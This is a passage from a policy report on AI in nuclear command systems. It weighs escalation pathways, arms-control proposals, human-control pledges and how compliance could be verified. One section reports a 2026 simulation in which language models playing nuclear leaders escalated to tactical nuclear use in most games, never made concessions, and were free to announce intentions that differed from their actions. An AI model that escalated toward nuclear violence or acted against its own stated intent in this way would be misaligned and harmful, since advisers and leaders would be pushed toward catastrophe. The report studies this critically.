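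Drones could turn these developments into a crisis. They now routinely cross the India–Pakistan border, and it is often unclear who launched them. Khan worries that one side might blame the other for a third party's strike while automated air defences were already responding. In a fast exchange, commanders might have only seconds to check whether a threat was real, and automation bias would make them less likely to question what the system reported.

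The same fighting could threaten nuclear forces without either side intending it. If AI-assisted surveillance exposed airbases, missile units and command centres, leaders might fear losing them at the start of a war. A cyberattack on communications shared by conventional and nuclear forces could cause a similar fear, especially if leaders suspected someone had altered their warning data.

Khan uses the crisis of May 2025 to show how quickly India and Pakistan can escalate, but identifies no AI error in it. The steps in the feared chain of events are plausible, but no documented crisis has yet followed all of them. Khan also points out that neither government has shown support for letting machines make nuclear decisions. The AI that either government uses in its warning and command systems remains largely hidden, and there is no outside assessment of Pakistan like the one Patil and Rawat made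 of India.

### Which dangers require AI inside NC3

Manpreet Sethi's January 2026 APLN brief describes four ways AI could weaken deterrence. Little is publicly known about AI in the nuclear systems of China, North Korea, India or Pakistan, so it matters whether each danger arises only if those systems use AI.

The first pathway is fear that AI-assisted tracking could expose second-strike forces. Sethi expects a threatened state to keep its weapons on higher alert or develop ways to evade detection, as Russia has with its Status-6 torpedo, also called Poseidon. This can happen without AI in any state's NC3, because the software is used in surveillance and targeting. Chinese fears of American sensors and North Korean fears of the kill chain are both examples of this pathway.

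The second is fear that an enemy could break into NC3 or deceive the people who run it. Sethi mentions AI-enabled cyber operations and deepfakes of a national leader making a nuclear threat, both of which an attacker could use against a command system with no AI in it. She also includes quantum computers that could break the encryption protecting launch codes, but quantum computing is a separate technology, and its dangers should not count as evidence about AI. Putting AI inside NC3 would increase the danger, because an intruder could then also corrupt the AI's training data.

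AI inside NC3 matters most in the third pathway, compressed decision time. Software that saves time could give leaders, like warning officers, longer to think, or it could put them under pressure to respond faster. Sethi recalls that John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political way out. AI in conventional forces can also shorten decision time, as Khan argues for South Asia, because the fighting can advance before leaders have met.

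The fourth pathway, the belief that a rival could win, requires no working AI. A state may plan to use nuclear weapons early if it thinks it has fallen far behind, or take greater risks if it trusts its own systems too much, and secrecy makes both mistakes easier.

Keeping AI out of NC3 would leave most of these dangers in place. It would help with the third pathway and remove one weakness from the second, but do little about the first or the fourth.

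Sethi nonetheless thinks that deterrence is partly insulated from AI, because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon. How uncertain the attacker is depends on the size of the arsenal. If an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each of *n* launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that no launcher survives is *pⁿ*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
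|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. A good decoy might fool the software every time, or a breakthrough in tracking might expose every launcher at once. Still, based on these numbers, Sethi's argument seems much stronger for a large, well-hidden force than for a small one.

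It also applies better to the attacker's reasoning than to the defender's. If the defender had ten launchers and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived to retaliate, which should deter almost any attacker. But the defender would face a 35% chance of losing all ten, and might fire first even though its rival had no intention of attacking.

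## Toda's recommendations and the evidence for them

Most of the dangers Sethi describes would remain even if governments kept AI out of NC3, so measures aimed at weapons, or at relations between rivals, may do as much good as rules about software. Most of Toda's suggestions are of that kind. Toda appears not to have published a set of recommendations on AI in nuclear command, but a few ideas came out of the Geneva conference, and its older nuclear papers contain broader proposals that would also limit the damage from faulty software.

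### Proposals from the Geneva conference

The technology session in Geneva began from the difficulty that civilian and military AI can be almost identical, companies do much of the inventing, and inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles. According to Foedit, one presentation suggested verifying observable behaviour and effects instead of policing research. Foedit gives no example, but one might be a rule that drones stay a set distance from a rival's missile bases. Radars could check that without anyone knowing what software the drones were running.

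The same presentation proposed small "clubs" of states that control access to chips, computing power or space launch services. A state that broke the club's rules would lose its supply. The United States already does something similar on its own. In November 2026, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

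Clubs would probably do little about AI in NC3. A program that sorts radar tracks needs far less computing power than a leading language model, and a nuclear-armed government would give its command system priority for whatever chips it had. The United States, Russia, China and India also launch their own satellites. A club that one rival runs against another is unlikely to reassure the excluded rival.

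Foedit also reports the view that governments cannot keep pace alone, so companies should help with verification. A company might certify which tests a system had passed. The summary includes the question of what would motivate companies to do this, but no answer. A contractor that builds warning software sells to its own government and usually works under secrecy rules. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. It points out that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

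The last proposal was regional dialogue, on the grounds that global frameworks struggle to keep up with technology. The example given was a recent China–France dialogue on reducing risk in the South China Sea. Foedit does not describe what the two governments discussed, so the example shows only that China is willing to discuss military risk with a Western nuclear power. Perry World House thinks the problem of pace is often overstated. In its view, the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can adopt AI, and that is slow enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years.

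### Lower alert and regional restraint

Kulkarni's 2022 brief on China, India and Pakistan has the most detailed proposals of any Toda publication discussed here. Kulkarni recommends that the three countries first negotiate a formal commitment to keep their nuclear weapons off alert or at low alert. India and Pakistan did not keep their weapons deployed at the time, and experts believed that China's were also at a lower level of alert, so the agreement would have put existing practice in writing.

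Keeping nuclear weapons off alert may be the best protection against faulty warning software, although Kulkarni did not propose it with AI in mind. If crews need hours to prepare a weapon, a false alarm cannot lead to a launch within minutes, and officers have time to find the mistake, whatever software the warning centre uses. But India and China have been developing sea-based nuclear weapons and missiles stored in canisters, which take less time to launch, and Kulkarni warns that both could make a non-alert status difficult to maintain.

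The brief also suggests a No First Use agreement between China and India, which each already have such a policy. China would have to accept India's status as a nuclear-armed state, which it has refused to do because India is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pakistan does not support No First Use because it relies on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. Kulkarni hopes that China could eventually bring Pakistan into three-way talks.

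The more modest measures include an agreement on handling incidents at sea, communication links between the three navies, and a better system for notifying each other of nuclear accidents. Military chiefs would meet in working groups to discuss common problems, including the effects of disruptive technologies. The brief comes closest to a proposal on AI when it suggests that the three countries explore guidelines on strategic technologies, including cyber-weapons and lethal autonomous weapons. All of these measures would be hard to verify. India and Pakistan had no verification measures between them, which Kulkarni attributes to distrust and a lack of technical expertise.

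John Carlson, a fellow of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat, apply similar ideas to the whole Asia-Pacific in their October 2025 paper for Toda. They count eight nuclear-armed states with strategic interests in the region, too many for the old two-party treaties. They want clearer nuclear doctrines, lower readiness and smaller deployed arsenals, backed by verification and sustained diplomacy.

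Carlson and Tilemann also name countries that could lead. China has a No First Use policy, Indonesia has credibility as a non-aligned country, and South Korea has an obvious interest because it borders North Korea. Japan and Australia have long argued for nuclear restraint. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the East Asia Summit could host the talks. As the 2026 NPT review conference approached, they urged governments to act, but Perry World House notes that the conference ended in May without an agreed outcome.

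AI complicates two of these ideas, arsenal reductions and lower readiness. A small arsenal is easier to destroy than a large one, so a government worried about AI-assisted tracking may think reductions would invite an attack. Lower readiness carries a similar risk because weapons in known garrisons are easy targets, and moving them out during a crisis can look like preparation for war. Governments would accept both measures more easily if surveillance near nuclear forces were limited, and the Geneva idea of verifying behaviour could help with those limits.

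### APLN's limits on AI in command systems

The most specific proposals about command systems come from APLN rather than Toda. Sethi recommends an air gap, with no electronic connection between early warning and launch commands, so that a warning could reach the launch system only through people. She would also restrict AI to decision support, prohibit autonomous weapons for delivering nuclear warheads, and ban cyberattacks on NC3 and on crisis communication channels.

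An air gap would stop a software error from triggering a launch directly, and would make it harder for an intruder in the warning network to reach the launch system. But people would still relay warnings across the gap, and if they believed a false warning from the software, they would pass it on. Under the ban on cyberattacks, a government that found an intrusion would struggle to tell whether its rival had broken the agreement, because spying on a network and preparing to attack it can begin the same way.

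The rule about decision support depends on AI giving tolerable advice and on a human being able to judge it. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis and why a government might want to remove the human.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

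On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

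At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had selected. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions.

These figures are weaker evidence that AI models favor nuclear war than they seem, because the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear fighting also destroyed both sides' forces, but making concessions meant giving ground. In some scenarios, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players in the same game, so it is unclear how much more restrained people would have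 been.

The effect of deadlines is more useful evidence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. With a deadline, its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have also replaced the three in the study.

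Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The simulation had no radars, warning officers or human president, so it provides no evidence about software that filters missile tracks. It is more relevant to Sethi's rule about decision support. A model that seems cautious in tests without deadlines may give much more aggressive advice when time is short, as it always is in a real missile warning. Anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser would need to test it under deadlines, ideally in a setting where restraint could win.

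### Automated nuclear threats

In the second study, an August 2026 essay titled *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a government might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer has no fear of death, so giving it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

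*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), published in January, reports the experiments behind the essay. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The threat was ordinary in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from those to the ordinary one.

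| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

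The second experiment used milder wording, leaving out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Because there were so few politicians, they read both versions, in random order.

The August essay states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. But the politicians put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, even though they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

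The experiments measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, so they cannot show whether an automated system would work or whether a real government would give in. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. This removed a major uncertainty, because a real government might be bluffing about a system it had never activated.

Schwartz and Horowitz identify a motive that Toda's proposals largely overlook. An aggressive government might deliberately give up human control over its nuclear weapons if doing so makes its threats more effective. Discussions of AI in NC3 tend to assume instead that governments want to keep control and might lose it by mistake. A government with this motive would have a reason to refuse any pledge of human control, or to break one publicly. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain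 and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

### The Biden–Xi statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known such commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary also included this affirmation, the newspaper Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

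Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. But it was a political declaration rather than a treaty, and it didn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. Biden has since left office. The closest thing to a renewal came after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

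Bessent's version covers every major military operation, which would presumably include a nuclear launch, though his reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. It is weaker in one respect, because an officer who approves whatever a machine proposes is involved but not really in control. Neither side has explained how human involvement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Perry World House wrote that same month that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but had made no formal commitment to renounce one. The principle is therefore a shared position that either president could drop without breaking a treaty.

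The 2024 wording also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose that one AI system misidentifies a missile test as an attack, and another drafts three responses for the president, all of them strikes. If the president freely chooses one, a human has controlled the decision, as the statement requires, even though AI supplied the false warning and left out the option of waiting.

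American policy under Biden went somewhat further, calling for a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. "Informing" would cover the officers who assess a warning and brief the president. The policy requires a person at that stage but does not limit what the software may do there or how far the person may rely on it.

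Washington and Beijing have made more progress on communication. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

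These steps resemble the dialogue that Toda's writers recommend, but it is unclear whether an AI "incident" would include a fault in a nuclear warning system. Even if it did, a government might be reluctant to report one, since doing so would reveal to a rival that its early warning was unreliable.

### What outsiders could verify

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include an air gap or a rule that two independent sensors must confirm an attack before anyone briefs the head of state. It is hard to prove to a rival that such rules are in force.

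States can verify behaviour when it is visible from outside. Satellites can detect launchers leaving their garrisons, and other states can track a missile test. But other states cannot see whether an officer spent five minutes checking an alarm or accepted it in ten seconds. That behaviour matters most, but it may become visible only after a launch, because a correctly dismissed false alarm may leave no outward sign.

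Inspecting the software would not settle the matter either. The same computers can run old code or a new AI model, and engineers could replace the approved version after the inspectors left. A government would also have good reason to refuse an inspection, because a rival who learned how the warning software worked would know better how to fool it.

The Geneva proposal is therefore better suited to Kulkarni's low-alert agreement than to a pledge of human control. Outsiders could look for signs that a state was preparing land-based missiles, although submarines at sea would be much harder to check. Governments may not be able to verify each other's software, but they could exchange their rules for confirming an alarm, or describe how they test a system without revealing the system. This could help two governments that both wanted to avoid an accident, though it would not catch one that cheated.

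### Could AI lower the risk?

Some writers think the focus on AI is misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines. Such a system would have to resist enemies who fed it false data and, like warning software, it would lack real training data. American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

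Recent history supports the view that human decisions are the greater danger. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The danger was that one leader might choose to use nuclear weapons, and keeping AI out of Russian command systems would not have removed it.

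This is a good reply to the fear that a machine will start a war on its own, but it is less convincing about warning and decision support, where AI affects what humans believe. A leader already considering nuclear use is also the most likely to act on a mistaken warning, so the two dangers can reinforce each other.

Schwartz and Horowitz also set out the case that AI could make deterrence more stable, partly by making warning more accurate. They add that AI helps less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort. The benefit would therefore be greater for the United States and China watching each other than for any country watching North Korea.

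AI could also search a country's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. This is probably the safest of the proposed uses, because engineers can check each finding without time pressure, and a mistaken one would waste some of their time rather than raise a false alarm.

A more radical argument favours automated retaliation, on the model of the Soviet Dead Hand. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Critics reply that automated systems fail, sometimes too fast for people to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear launch cannot be undone. The Estonian scenario raises another objection, that a machine built to guarantee retaliation could also help an aggressor keep conquered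 territory.

Even a good warning system helps only if people trust it to the right degree. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust software less than they should. An officer who distrusts the software in this way might ignore a correct message that no attack was under way. When asked about accidental launches, the British public leaned towards distrust, while the politicians did not. Neither result is much evidence about trained officers at a warning console, and there is little public research on how they use such software.
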